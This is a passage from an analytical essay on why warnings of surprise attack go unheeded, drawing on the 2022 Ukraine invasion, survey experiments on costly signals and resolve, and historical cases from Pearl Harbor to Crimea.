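American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2002 and 2003 still hurt the two countries' credibility nearly two decades later. A high-ranking French officer said that French officials had suspected the Americans of "telling us lies" about how precise their intelligence was, in order to push France into something aggressive. A former Dutch officer also said that French and German reluctance came from the Iraq War, and thought the distrust lingered particularly between the French and the Americans.

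American officials tried to overcome this disbelief. From October 2021 they downgraded the classification of large amounts of sensitive intelligence to share it with allies and the public. They also published some Russian plans in advance, including one for a false-flag operation, a staged attack that Russia could blame on Ukraine. According to one interviewee, American officials said in briefings in November 2021 that they assessed with high confidence that Russia intended to invade. Several allies still disputed the assessment of Putin's intentions, even when they accepted the reports on troops and supplies.

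The memory of Iraq was a good reason to ask how the Americans knew what Putin intended, but not to dismiss their warning. An agency that has made a confident and disastrous mistake deserves closer questioning the next time, and outsiders could not easily check intelligence about what Putin had decided. But the Iraqi weapons programme was supposedly hidden, while anyone could see the Russian build-up on commercial satellite images. There was also less reason to suspect the United States of seeking a pretext for war. It wanted to go to war in 2003, whereas in December 2021 Biden publicly ruled out sending American ground troops to Ukraine.

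How much difference Iraq made is hard to judge, because governments with close economic or political ties to Russia had other reasons to reject the warning, and an old intelligence failure is a respectable reason to give in public or in an interview. The damage that the false alarm of May 1973 did to Israel's chief of staff is easier to trace.

### Public calm in Kyiv

Many allies looked to Ukraine's leaders for guidance. President Volodymyr Zelensky had drawn attention to the Russian troops in November 2021, but as the warnings intensified he asked allies to calm down. A former senior NATO official recalled the message that talk of an imminent invasion was causing problems inside Ukraine. A Dutch foreign ministry official said that Zelensky was trying to attract Western businesses and that fear of war was a major obstacle. The Guardian's February 2026 account, based on more than 100 interviews,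 also points to economic and political reasons for the Ukrainian leadership's calm, as well as the memory of Iraq.

Sweijs and colleagues treat Zelensky's attitude as another possible case of poliheuristic bias, which would mean he failed to see the war coming because he could not face its cost. But a leader may also see a war coming and say little, because frightened investors and citizens would damage the country before any fighting began. The Dutch official recalled that some Ukrainian colleagues agreed with the public position in private and others did not. Kyiv's public calm therefore concealed at least some disagreement, and we cannot infer from it what Zelensky himself believed. His private orders would be better evidence, since a leader who is only pretending to be calm should be quietly preparing for war.

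Allies took Ukraine's public calm at face value. A high-ranking French officer said they had not thought much of the explicit American warnings, "especially because the Ukrainian authorities themselves" did not believe in a large-scale invasion. The allies gave Ukraine's statements too much weight. If Zelensky would have appealed for calm whether or not he expected an invasion, then by Bayes' rule his appeal should hardly have changed anyone's estimate. Ukrainians knew Russia well, and their private doubts deserved attention, but a government whose economy depends on reassurance is a poor source of public warnings about its own danger.

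### Reasons to doubt an invasion

The doubters had several reasonable arguments. Russia had massed troops in April 2021 without invading. Its yearly exercises also involved build-ups, and a senior Dutch officer said this build-up had looked normal at first. Many officials concluded that Putin was using the troops to extract concessions, and American officials initially thought so too. On this reading, Russia's December demands were an extreme opening bid, and the military preparations had to look convincing for the bluff to work.

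The denials were a much weaker argument. Putin would have denied planning an invasion whether he was bluffing or not. Admitting it would have helped Ukraine prepare, so his denials were almost no evidence either way.

Two reasonable officials could disagree even about more informative evidence, such as the blood supplies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both start with a 10% chance of a full-scale invasion and agree that an army about to invade would move blood forward 80% of the time. The first thinks a bluffing army would do so only 10% of the time, so the news should raise that official's estimate to 47%. The second thinks Russia stages its bluffs thoroughly and would move blood forward in 40% of them, so that official's estimate should rise only to 18%. A German official interviewed later thought the blood "should have been a clearer message", but how clear it was depended on how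 far one expected Russia to go to make a bluff convincing.

The case for doubt also weakened over time. Russian units stayed through the winter after the exercise had ended, and the preparations became larger and more specific. Sweijs and colleagues use the term "N+1 fallacy" for the expectation that each crisis will resemble the last, with only minor escalation. It is unclear when Putin decided to invade. If he had not decided by the autumn, officials who saw the build-up as coercion at that time may have been right, and those who repeated the argument in mid-February were relying on an outdated judgement.

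Officials across the alliance expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly, and some heard that Kyiv would fall within 72 hours. Yet many also thought an invasion would be too damaging for Putin to attempt. The two beliefs are compatible if the main damage would come from sanctions and a long insurgency after the victory, which American and French officials did expect. But a leader who cared less about sanctions and expected little resistance would see an opportunity with few drawbacks.

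Overestimating Russia also discouraged governments from helping Ukraine, including those that believed the warning. Sending weapons seemed pointless if Ukraine would collapse in three days, and worse than pointless if it might give Russia a pretext. The Americans correctly predicted the invasion but underestimated how well Ukraine would fight. Better evidence of Putin's intentions would have corrected the doubters' mistake about the invasion, but not their mistake about Ukraine's army.

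### Interviews after the event

Sweijs and colleagues conducted the interviews between March 2024 and January 2025, when everyone knew that Russia had invaded and that Ukraine had held out. They acknowledge the risk of hindsight bias, and some answers seem to show it. One high-ranking NATO officer said it was "immediately clear" that the build-up in April 2021 was a large-scale invasion, but Russia withdrew part of the force and did not invade for another ten months.

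Officials' memories also conflict. A senior NATO official recalled a consensus at least a month before the attack that war was coming. Another recalled that disbelief persisted after the Munich Security Conference, which ended four days before the attack. They may have been thinking of different people, but this is hard to check because the interviews were anonymous. Anonymity probably made officials more candid about their mistakes, but it also let them say that "we" had all failed, which is more comfortable than naming whoever rejected a particular report.

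Sweijs and colleagues selected countries partly because they could reach policymakers there, and they do not claim that the sample is representative. They interviewed nobody from the governments of Poland, the Baltic states or Ukraine, so their account of why the eastern allies believed the warning depends on public statements and on what Western officials thought of them. The Dutch defence ministry sponsored the research and its officials were among the interviewees, although the researchers say the ministry did not interfere.

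The most useful missing comparison is with the spring of 2021. Officials who dismissed the build-up then as intimidation were right, at least about the months that followed. If they reasoned the same way the next winter, their habits of thought cannot by themselves explain why they were wrong the second time. Notes and assessments written in April 2021 would be a better test of this than the same people's memories three years later.

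## Experiments on how people judge threats and promises

Interviews can't separate the possible reasons why some officials doubted that Russia would invade, but experiments are better suited to this. Researchers can randomly assign people to read the same crisis story with or without a threat. If the groups' average judgements differ by more than chance would explain, the threat caused the difference. But the crisis is usually invented, and the readers lose nothing by misjudging it.

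Most of these experiments measure perceived resolve, which is how willing people think an actor is to fight or make other sacrifices rather than back down.

### Public threats and mobilisation

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested whether politicians respond to costly signals as the theory assumes. They ran a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and the public. The signals were a public threat, which ties a leader's hands, and a military mobilisation, which sinks costs. Both signals raised estimates of resolve in both groups.

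The politicians disagreed about how credible the signals were, and their judgements varied with their general outlook on foreign policy but not with their military or political experience. Formal models usually assume that a signal means the same to everyone who sees it. The archives already gave reason to doubt this, since Reagan and Weinberger drew different conclusions from the same Soviet concessions. If outlook matters more than experience, putting experienced people in charge of judging threats won't remove the disagreement.

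Signals are only one of the things people consider when they judge a country's resolve. In *Research*, a page of summaries of published work, Kertzer describes a conjoint experiment with Renshon and Yarhi-Milo. This type of experiment randomly varies many features of a description at once to estimate the separate effect of each. About 2,000 American adults judged the resolve of countries in disputes, and they relied heavily on each country's military capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions.

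Judging resolve partly by capability is usually sensible, because a strong country risks less by fighting. But it leads people to underestimate a weak actor that is determined to fight anyway. Israeli analysts made roughly this mistake about Egypt in 1973 and Hamas in 2023, although a survey of Americans can't show that judging resolve by capability was the reason.

Respondents also thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies, as did a group of elite decision-makers tested separately. This fits poorly with the theory of tied hands, which led many scholars to expect that threats from leaders who answer to voters would be especially credible. In later experiments on Knesset members and six national samples in four democracies, the same researchers found that people think much better of democracies' performance in wars than in crises, so democracies may have more trouble convincing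 others that they will fight than fighting well.

### How costly a signal has to be

An experiment must compare several levels of cost to show how costly a signal needs to be. Quek did this with 1,707 American adults, recruited in December 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of cost and a cost level of 0 (costless), 2 or 10 (extremely costly). Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

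| Kind of cost | When X bears it | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Already, whatever X does next | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if X backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment | Later, whatever X does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible | Already, but X recovers it by carrying out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

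High costs made the threat more credible in three of the experiments. The increase for installment costs could easily be due to chance. Quek suggests that people discount future costs, just as they discount future income.

A cost of 2 made a reliable difference only with reducible costs. For the other three kinds, the averages were slightly lower than for a costless threat, though this could be due to chance. Participants knew the scale ran to 10, so a cost of 2 may have looked like a deliberate choice to do little. Fearon had guessed that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve in this way. If so, a speaker who wants to be believed may gain nothing from a token sacrifice.

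Reducible costs had the largest effect, and they were the only kind that worked when they were small. Quek gives real examples of preparations that are useful mainly if a war follows. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantanamo Bay. Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received that report just before he decided to write his letter of 26 October 1962 proposing a peaceful settlement. He learned at about the same time that American forces had moved to a higher state of alert, so the hospital report may not have been decisive. Russia's movement of blood supplies in January 2022 was a similar preparation. Quek's results suggest it should have been persuasive, but many allied officials still expected no invasion.

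In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of the people who read about a costless threat still found it credible. The theory of cheap talk predicts more doubt, because the side making the threat had every reason to bluff.

The four costless versions describe the same threat, since X pays and recovers nothing in any of them, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Quek assigned people at random, so the most likely explanation is the wording. This gap of 1.34 points is bigger than the effect of a high cost in every experiment except the one on reducible costs. Comparisons between rows of the table are therefore much less reliable than comparisons within a row, which are fairly safe. For example, the tied-hands threat with a cost of 10 got almost the same rating as the reducible-cost threat, even though raising the cost changed the tied-hands rating far less.

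In an earlier study, published in 2016, Quek had people play a signalling game with real payoffs. Players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, as the theory predicts. Their opponents followed the theory less closely, and were just as likely to give way without a costly signal as with one. In theory, only resolved players should have paid the cost, which was set at 2, so paying it should have fully revealed their resolve. Among people who received a costless threat, 51% of an online sample and 56% of a sample from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave way.

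### The Iran nuclear deal

Quek left real countries out of the scenarios so that people's opinions of them would not affect the answers. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) instead reports two survey experiments that asked members of the American public about a real case, the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. A concession that requires a sacrifice is supposed to reassure people who distrust the country making it. In these experiments, the people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so the concession pushed opinions further apart.

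They attribute this to motivated scepticism, the habit of accepting information that fits one's outlook and looking for faults in information that doesn't. The archives contain plausible examples, such as American agencies treating Gorbachev's proposals as propaganda.

Opinions can also move apart when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance that Iran is sincere and another thinks there is a 10% chance. Both agree that a sincere government is four times as likely as an insincere one to make a certain concession, and Iran then makes it. By Bayes' rule, the first person should move to 80% and the second to about 31%. The gap between them grows from 40 points to about 49, although neither is biased. If they had started at 80% and 50%, the same concession would have moved them to about 94% and 80%, narrowing the gap from 30 points to about 14. Polarisation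 is therefore better evidence of bias when researchers know what people believed beforehand and how informative each of them thought the concession was.

Kertzer and colleagues seem right to conclude that anyone sending a signal needs to know the outlook of those receiving it. They studied reassurance, but threats might work differently. If people react to threats in the same way, an announcement of hostile plans will mostly alarm those who were already worried, and governments will find it least convincing when it contradicts their existing policy.

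One possible way to correct such misjudgements is to ask people to imagine the adversary's position. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tried this in a survey experiment in China and the United States, published in 2024. The exercise significantly changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation. Understanding how the other side sees a dispute may make that side seem more dangerous, which would be useful before a real attack but harmful in a crisis that neither side wants.

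### Judging signals in groups

Governments usually assess threats in meetings. In an experiment published in October 2025, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes compared how groups and individuals judged an adversary's resolve before and after receiving new information. Groups made significantly higher initial estimates than individuals, but revised them less in response to the new information. In small groups, first impressions may therefore matter more than any later signal, costly or not.

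This could help explain why institutions keep a mistaken theory for so long, as Israeli Military Intelligence did with "the concept". It doesn't explain why they adopt a reassuring theory in the first place, since the groups in the experiment were at first more impressed by the adversary than individuals were. A cabinet with the same tendencies would take a new threat seriously at first and then be slow to notice that it had faded.

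Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue found a different pattern in *Are more heads more motivated than one?*. Groups and individuals began with similar beliefs, but after talking, the groups revised theirs in a more self-serving way, and over time they became more pessimistic and less accurate than individuals. Groups with stronger self-serving motives exchanged more messages and were less likely to stick to the first proposal. This suggests that groups sometimes talk themselves into a new and worse belief rather than stubbornly keeping an old one. The two teams gave their groups different tasks, so both results may be right, but neither supports the hope that discussion alone will correct individual errors.

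Changing who takes part doesn't seem to help much either. In three large experiments published in 2022, Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne tested biases that tend to make people more hawkish, including reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether a leader made the decision or the members decided as equals. More diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. The experiments did not test the bias towards dismissing warnings, so diversity might still reduce that bias, but we can't assume it would.

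### Who gives the warning

The effect of information can also depend on who presents it. In a conjoint experiment by Jost and Kertzer (2024), Americans chose between cabinet advisers who gave conflicting information. Participants deferred heavily to advisers with military credentials, even on issues that had nothing to do with the military. They showed the same preference in a separate question about candidates for cabinet posts.

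People were therefore responding to the prestige of the armed forces as well as to relevant expertise. If this carries over to AI, the public might give more weight to a general's warning about a dangerous model than to an engineer's, even when the engineer knows the model better. Credentials are a reasonable shortcut for people who can't assess the evidence themselves, but they are a poor guide when the most prestigious people know little about the particular danger.

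### Why public threats matter more in the laboratory

Public threats raised Israeli politicians' estimates of resolve. But Katagiri and Min found that public threats over Berlin barely affected the White House, and Israeli officials paid little attention to Sadat's speeches. The experiments provide evidence on some of the possible reasons for this difference.

Ordinary survey respondents do not seem to be more gullible than officials, since the Knesset members also responded to public threats. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. Intelligence analysts might still differ from politicians, because they spend their careers looking for deception.

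A more promising explanation is that an experiment has almost no noise. A participant reads about a single threat in a short text, whereas the White House had to pick out the threats over Berlin from many other Soviet statements. Brutger, Kertzer and three colleagues (2023) tested part of this by repeating a range of survey experiments with more or less detail. Making a scenario more or less hypothetical made no substantive difference, but adding contextual detail weakened the effects. Some people who read the longer texts may have overlooked the important sentence, and others may have found better reasons for their answers in the added detail. In either case, a signal that works well in a short text should have less effect in a real crisis.

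Experimenters can also specify penalties that real observers have to guess. Quek told participants in the tied-hands experiment exactly what X would lose by backing down. Israeli officials had no such figure for Sadat, but they had seen him let his "year of decision" pass in 1971 and remain in office. They could reasonably conclude that a broken deadline would not ruin him, which made his later threats look more like cheap talk. In both settings, people had reason to believe a threat only to the extent that backing down seemed likely to hurt whoever made it.

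Sadat also had a record of empty threats, which the unnamed Country X did not. Respondents in the conjoint experiment gave considerable weight to past actions, so such a record would probably have lowered their estimates. But reading that a country once bluffed is different from having ordered an unnecessary mobilisation because of the bluff. An experiment on the damage from false alarms would need to make people pay for precautions over many rounds, then measure whether they stop believing warnings, stop acting on them, or both.

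Survey participants also don't have to act on what they believe, so they lack an official's motive to doubt an unwelcome warning. Quek's games offer only weak support for this explanation. Players with something at stake ignored a costly signal, but they may have just found it unconvincing. The signal cost 2, and a sunk cost of 2 also failed to make threats more credible in the later survey, when participants had nothing at stake. A better test would repeat the game with a signal that costs 10 and vary how much it costs the receiver to respond.

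Finally, participants in the experiments had an easier judgment to make than officials facing a surprise attack. Quek's participants had to judge whether X would fight if Z refused a specific demand, and they could treat X's ability to fight as given. Officials also have to judge when the attack will come, what form it will take and whether the enemy can carry it out. Israeli officers could have given Hamas the highest score for hostility and still dismissed its invasion plan as unrealistic.

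## Comparisons with heeded warnings, false alarms and attempted remedies

Most research on surprise starts with a disaster and looks for its causes. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who reviewed intelligence failures for the CIA, called this "searching on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. Even if every surprised leader held rigid beliefs, that would not show that the beliefs caused the surprise, because leaders who heeded their warnings may have been just as rigid. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) admits that his own studies of Iran and Iraq have this weakness, though he thinks examining failures closely can still make a cause plausible.

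### The missing cases

The objection applies to announced intentions in two ways. Researchers pick attacks that happened, so they can't say how often attackers carry out the attacks they announce. They also pick attacks that surprised the victim, so they can't say how often governments heed an announcement. A table shows the first of these gaps.

| | Carried out | Not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Egypt's attack on Israel, 1973; al-Qaeda's attacks on Americans. Widely studied. | Khrushchev's ultimatums over Berlin, 1958 and 1961; Sadat's "year of decision", 1971. Seldom counted. |
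| Not announced | Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, 1941; the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, 1968. Widely studied. | All the states that said nothing and did nothing. Almost never counted. |

An observer needs both cells of the top row to find out how often announcements come true. Judging whether an announcement is evidence of a coming attack also requires the bottom row, because silent actors might attack just as often. Historians have described the left-hand column in great detail and mostly ignored the right. In the earlier example with 420 announcements, they would study the 40 sincere ones and miss the other 380.

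The argument about hindsight in Levite's *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise* (1987) also casts doubt on the left-hand column, because researchers may be seeing signals that exist only in retrospect. Public announcements are less open to this objection than fragments of intercepted radio traffic, since their wording and date are on record. But researchers still rely on hindsight to decide which speeches count as announcements. Sinwar's promise of a "roaring flood" seems like one now, but few people outside Gaza would remember the speech if Hamas had not attacked.

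Weather forecasters can do better because they record all four outcomes. In the spring of 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would strike particular districts. He was right in 28 of the 100 cases where he predicted a tornado and wrong in 23 of the 2,703 where he predicted none. Overall he was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that someone who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's forecasts were still useful, since a tornado was about 33 times as likely when he predicted one as when he didn't. No one could have known this from his many false alarms or his overall score alone.

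Eli Zeira, the Israeli intelligence chief who misjudged Egypt in 1973, later defended himself with a similar comparison. He imagined a red parrot that predicts war every day and a blue parrot that predicts peace every day. The blue parrot would be right for thousands of days in a row, so it would seem more believable. Zeira had a point about the odds, but neither parrot provides any information, because each makes the same prediction every day. A warning service has to be judged by whether it predicts war more often when war is coming.

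The story of the parrots comes from INSS's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024), in which the Israeli scholar Azar Gat lists 13 twentieth-century attempts to open a war with a surprise attack, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. All 13 achieved surprise. In response to common objections, Gat argues that historians know the century's wars too well to have missed any failed attempts, and that the unbroken run is astonishing even if attackers could wait until their victims relaxed.

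His first answer is convincing. The second is less so, because the list leaves out would-be attackers who gave up when they saw the victim mobilise, and those are the cases where warnings worked best. The list also omits build-ups that ended peacefully, and Gat himself says that interpreting a build-up as mere pressure is correct in many cases. He has shown that surprise is very likely once an attacker decides to go ahead, but this is little help in estimating how likely an attack is when a government sees troops gathering or hears a threat.

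### Threats that came to nothing

Khrushchev's Berlin ultimatums show why the neglected cell is hard to interpret. He threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the routes into Berlin if the Western powers did not leave the city. The first deadline passed while foreign ministers held talks, and he dropped the second in October 1961 without signing a treaty. Western troops stayed in Berlin until the 1990s.

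An official who had dismissed both ultimatums would have been right about the treaty. But Khrushchev may have been bluffing or changed his mind, or the Western response may have deterred him. In July 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for more than $3 billion in extra defence spending and for authority to call up reserves. The Berlin Wall also stopped East Germans from fleeing to the West, which gave Khrushchev part of what he wanted. A complete count of unfulfilled threats would include both bluffs and threats that the target had successfully resisted, so it would make threats look less sincere than they were.

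China's record suggests that the wording of a threat may matter. On 3 October 1950 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene in the Korean War if American troops crossed into North Korea. Officials in Washington thought he was bluffing, the troops crossed, and China attacked within weeks. From 1958 China also issued hundreds of "serious warnings" about American ships and aircraft near its coast, but did not go to war over any of them. Zhou had named a condition and an action, while the later warnings were closer to formal protests. Observers who treated all these statements alike would have concluded that China rarely meant what it said, and would have been badly wrong about Zhou's threat.

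### Iraq, an alarm that leaders believed

American leaders accepted the warning that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes and invaded in March 2003, but the warning was wrong. Iraq had denied having the programmes and had none, so the case belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. It shows what can happen when a government treats denials as lies and overestimates the strength of the evidence, but it can't show how often announced threats come true.

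Jervis, who also studied the case for the government, thinks the analysts made significant errors but drew reasonable inferences. He rejects two common explanations, pressure from the Bush administration and incompetence. At several points, he argues, the analysts' conclusion explained the available information better than the correct one did. He thinks better analysis would have made the estimate less certain but would not have changed its conclusion. If he is right, a wrong answer need not have come from bad reasoning, though studies of the disbelief before 1973 or 2022 often assume that it must have.

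A less certain estimate could still have mattered, because invasion is a drastic precaution that makes sense only if the danger is both grave and likely. The administration could also have waited, since United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and were still gathering evidence days before the war. But Jervis doubts that any honest estimate would have changed the decision. The administration already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, and the warning supported doing so. In 2001, by contrast, taking al-Qaeda's threats at face value pointed towards a war in Afghanistan, which officials considered inconceivable. When leaders heed a warning, it may be because it supports a policy they already favour.

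### Pearl Harbor and Midway

Six months after Pearl Harbor, the US Navy was ready for Japan's next major attack. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, codebreakers under Joseph Rochefort had worked for months to read a key Japanese naval code, and they concluded that Japan was planning to attack the American base at Midway. The messages referred to the target only as "AF". To confirm that AF was Midway, the Navy had the base report by unencrypted radio that its freshwater plant had broken down. Soon afterwards, the Japanese reported in their own messages that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, believed his codebreakers and sent his carriers to lie in wait, and they sank four Japanese carriers.

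Levite compared the two battles, and so did Dahl, the former naval intelligence officer who divided the literature into schools. In his 2013 book, Dahl studies successes as well as failures to find out what a warning needs. In a review of the book, the CIA historian Burkett (2017) writes that agencies have to collect the information, analyse it and get it to policymakers in time, and the policymakers have to be willing to accept it. In Dahl's successful cases, the agencies had precise, tactical intelligence and the leaders listened. He disagrees with Wohlstetter that the main problem at Pearl Harbor was separating signals from noise, and argues that Washington had too little specific information.

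If Dahl is right, an announced intention will seldom be enough, because it provides only strategic warning. Terrorism cases offer some support. Dahl's appendix lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012, so attackers fail far more often than the famous cases suggest. But police who learn of a plot can arrest the plotters at little political risk, so we can infer less from these successes about whether a president would mobilise an army on similar evidence.

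Burkett points out a weakness in Dahl's account. Dahl counts a correct warning that policymakers reject as an intelligence failure, on the grounds that the warning must have been unclear or not specific enough. He replies that a surprise does as much damage whether or not the analysts had "called it right". That is true, but classifying cases this way makes the theory hard to refute. If any rejected warning was by definition too vague, no case could show that leaders had ignored a clear one.

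Midway also differs from Pearl Harbor in too many ways for the comparison to settle the argument. By June 1942 the United States and Japan were at war, so nobody had to ask whether Japan would attack, only where. Moving the fleet was Nimitz's job, and he didn't have to fear provoking a war. Three explanations fit this pair of battles. Levite attributes the difference mainly to better information, and Dahl to better information combined with a receptive commander. Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott, who study the psychology of intelligence, attribute both outcomes largely to the influence of two individuals.

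### Pairs within one war

Bar-Joseph and McDermott tried to make fairer comparisons in their 2017 book. They paired the surprise at the start of a war with a second test of the same country's intelligence a few days or months later. The agencies, the enemy and often the leaders were the same both times.

Stalin rejected many warnings before Germany invaded in June 1941, suspecting that Britain was trying to drag him into a war. Four months later he accepted intelligence that Japan would not attack Siberia, and moved troops west in time to defend Moscow. Israel also acted on intelligence soon after being surprised. On 12 October 1973, six days after Egypt and Syria attacked, Mossad officials bypassed normal channels to tell their chief, who was in a meeting with Prime Minister Golda Meir, that Egypt was preparing a new offensive. Israel gave up its plan to seek a ceasefire, prepared for the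 offensive and defeated it.

The United States did not recover in the same way in Korea. North Korea's invasion in June 1950 surprised it, and so did China's intervention that autumn. General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, first insisted that captured Chinese soldiers were North Koreans, then called them volunteers when he could no longer defend that claim.

Bar-Joseph and McDermott explain the difference by personality. They argue that leaders learn less from a failure if they are narcissistic or have a strong need for cognitive closure, which is a wish to settle on an answer and stop looking. In *Roundtable 10-15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018), several specialists praised the comparisons but doubted the explanation. Dahl noted that the evidence that Stalin learned is mostly that he ignored intelligence the first time and listened the second. Joshua Rovner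 pointed out that if Stalin had erred again before Moscow, the theory would have attributed the error to his narcissism. To explain why he succeeded, Bar-Joseph and McDermott had to add that he had become afraid of making another mistake. Jeffrey Friedman observed that MacArthur bore little blame for the June surprise, so it was unclear what he should have learned from it.

Friedman also thought that warnings are easier to heed in wartime. This seems to be the most important difference between the ignored and heeded warnings in the two successful pairs. By 12 October Israel had already mobilised and suffered the economic damage, and nobody still worried about looking like the aggressor. Preparing for one more attack added little to those burdens. Stalin, too, no longer had to fear provoking Germany. The leaders may have become wiser, but precautions had also become much less burdensome, and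 we can't separate the two effects by comparing these pairs.

The comparison is still worth making for reform, because someone who has studied only failures cannot know what to keep. In the Watson Institute's *By deconstructing past military outcomes, Rose McDermott's book offers prescriptions* (2017), McDermott complains that the United States responds to failures by rejecting everything, even what works, and starting again.

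### Grading a warning in parts

A warning can also succeed in one respect and fail in another. Ikani proposes grading each warning separately on analysis (whether someone judged the threat accurately and in time), communication (whether the warning reached the right people) and political reception (whether decision-makers took it seriously). The five grades range from full success to complete failure. A warning can earn the top grade even if the harm occurs, so Ikani counts American intelligence on Ukraine in 2022 as a success with the Biden administration, although Russia invaded.

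She tried the scheme on three cases, using 23 public records along with other published accounts.

| Case | Analysis | Communication | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, as seen by the EU | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

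The election case is the clearest example of a warning that did not reach an institution's leaders. In 2014 Dutch intelligence broke into the network of a Russian hacking group called Cozy Bear, and in 2015 it told the Americans what the group was doing. The warning reached the FBI that summer. In September an FBI agent telephoned the Democratic National Committee, which the group had hacked, and the switchboard put him through to the help desk. An employee who later took his call doubted that he was really from the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, a few weeks before WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails. The delay is not evidence that the committee's leaders disbelieved the warning, because they had not heard it.

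In the Crimean case, ministers received the warning but discounted it. In October 2013 the EU's delegation in Moscow warned that Russia might use Crimea to retaliate if Ukraine signed an agreement with the EU, and early in 2014 the EU's consulate there reported troop movements. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers, Radosław Sikorski and Carl Bildt, pressed the warning on their colleagues in person, but others dismissed them as "Russia hawks". Some discounting was reasonable, since people who always expect the worst of Russia will sometimes be right by accident, but the consulate's reports of troop movements did not depend on anyone's opinion of Russia. Energy ties with Russia also gave several governments, including those of Germany and Italy, a reason not to listen.

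Ikani's grades are useful because they suggest different remedies. A better telephone procedure would have helped in 2016 but not for the EU in 2014. The grades are one scholar's judgements, and others might grade the cases differently. She presents the three cases as illustrations, without claiming they are typical. All three ended badly, so the selection problem remains, although someone could apply the same scheme to a warning that worked.

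### Dissenters and warning officers

Governments that have suffered a surprise often appoint someone to argue against the prevailing view, as Israel did after 1973. Laboratory evidence on devil's advocates is mixed. Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments in 1990 and found that people made better decisions when they received a devil's advocate's critique than when they received only an expert's recommendation. But in an experiment that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues published in 2001, a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated more and better ideas than someone playing devil's advocate. Little was at stake in these experiments, but they suggest that a formal critic is better than none, and that protecting officers who sincerely disagree would be better still.

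The United States tried a different remedy. From 1978 to 2011, it had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, whose job was to give explicit warning of major developments. In the summer of 1990, as Iraq massed troops near Kuwait, Charles Allen held the post. He issued a written warning of war on 25 July, eight days before the invasion. But most senior officials thought Saddam Hussein was only putting pressure on Kuwait over oil, and the government was unprepared. INSS includes the invasion among the 13 successful surprises. In 2022, when the post no longer existed, the United States correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Two cases are too few to evaluate the post, but they give little reason to think it was either necessary or sufficient.

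### Outside experts and rehearsals

Experts outside government can say awkward things without endangering a civil service career. They may matter particularly in Europe. *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020) points out that intelligence services there are relatively small and that much of the knowledge about threats comes from outside them.

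Michaels (2024), in *Caught off guard?*, studied what selected researchers at German think tanks and universities published between 1 November 2021 and 23 February 2022, the eve of the invasion of Ukraine. She found a steady flow of timely, accurate and convincing warnings. Experts she interviewed said that the government had shown little interest in discussing a large-scale attack. This is good evidence that German officials could have found accurate warnings in public sources, but weaker evidence that they could have known whom to believe. Other scholars think that most academics and think-tank analysts failed to foresee the invasion, and the experts whom French officials consulted expected something smaller. Ikani reports that in 2014, just before Russia moved into Crimea, only 14% of 905 international relations scholars polled thought an annexation likely. It is also a little odd to call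 the German warnings "convincing", since Michaels adopts a definition that includes a demonstrated ability to persuade policymakers, and the warnings did not persuade these policymakers.

Rehearsals have a clearer record of finding problems than of fixing them. British officials held two pandemic exercises in 2016, Alice and Cygnus. The Cygnus report concluded that the country's preparations were "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic and recommended better information sharing. Poor information sharing was one of the main failures when COVID-19 arrived. Ikani puts much of the blame on planning for the wrong disease. The government's 2018 risk assessment gave pandemic influenza the maximum impact score of 5 and newly identified infections a 3. Influenza spreads less often from people without symptoms than COVID-19 does. But Exercise Alice had simulated an outbreak of MERS, which is caused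 by another coronavirus, and the government learned little from this closer rehearsal. An exercise can make a danger easier to imagine, but it doesn't provide the money or attention needed to act on its findings.

### Triggers agreed in advance

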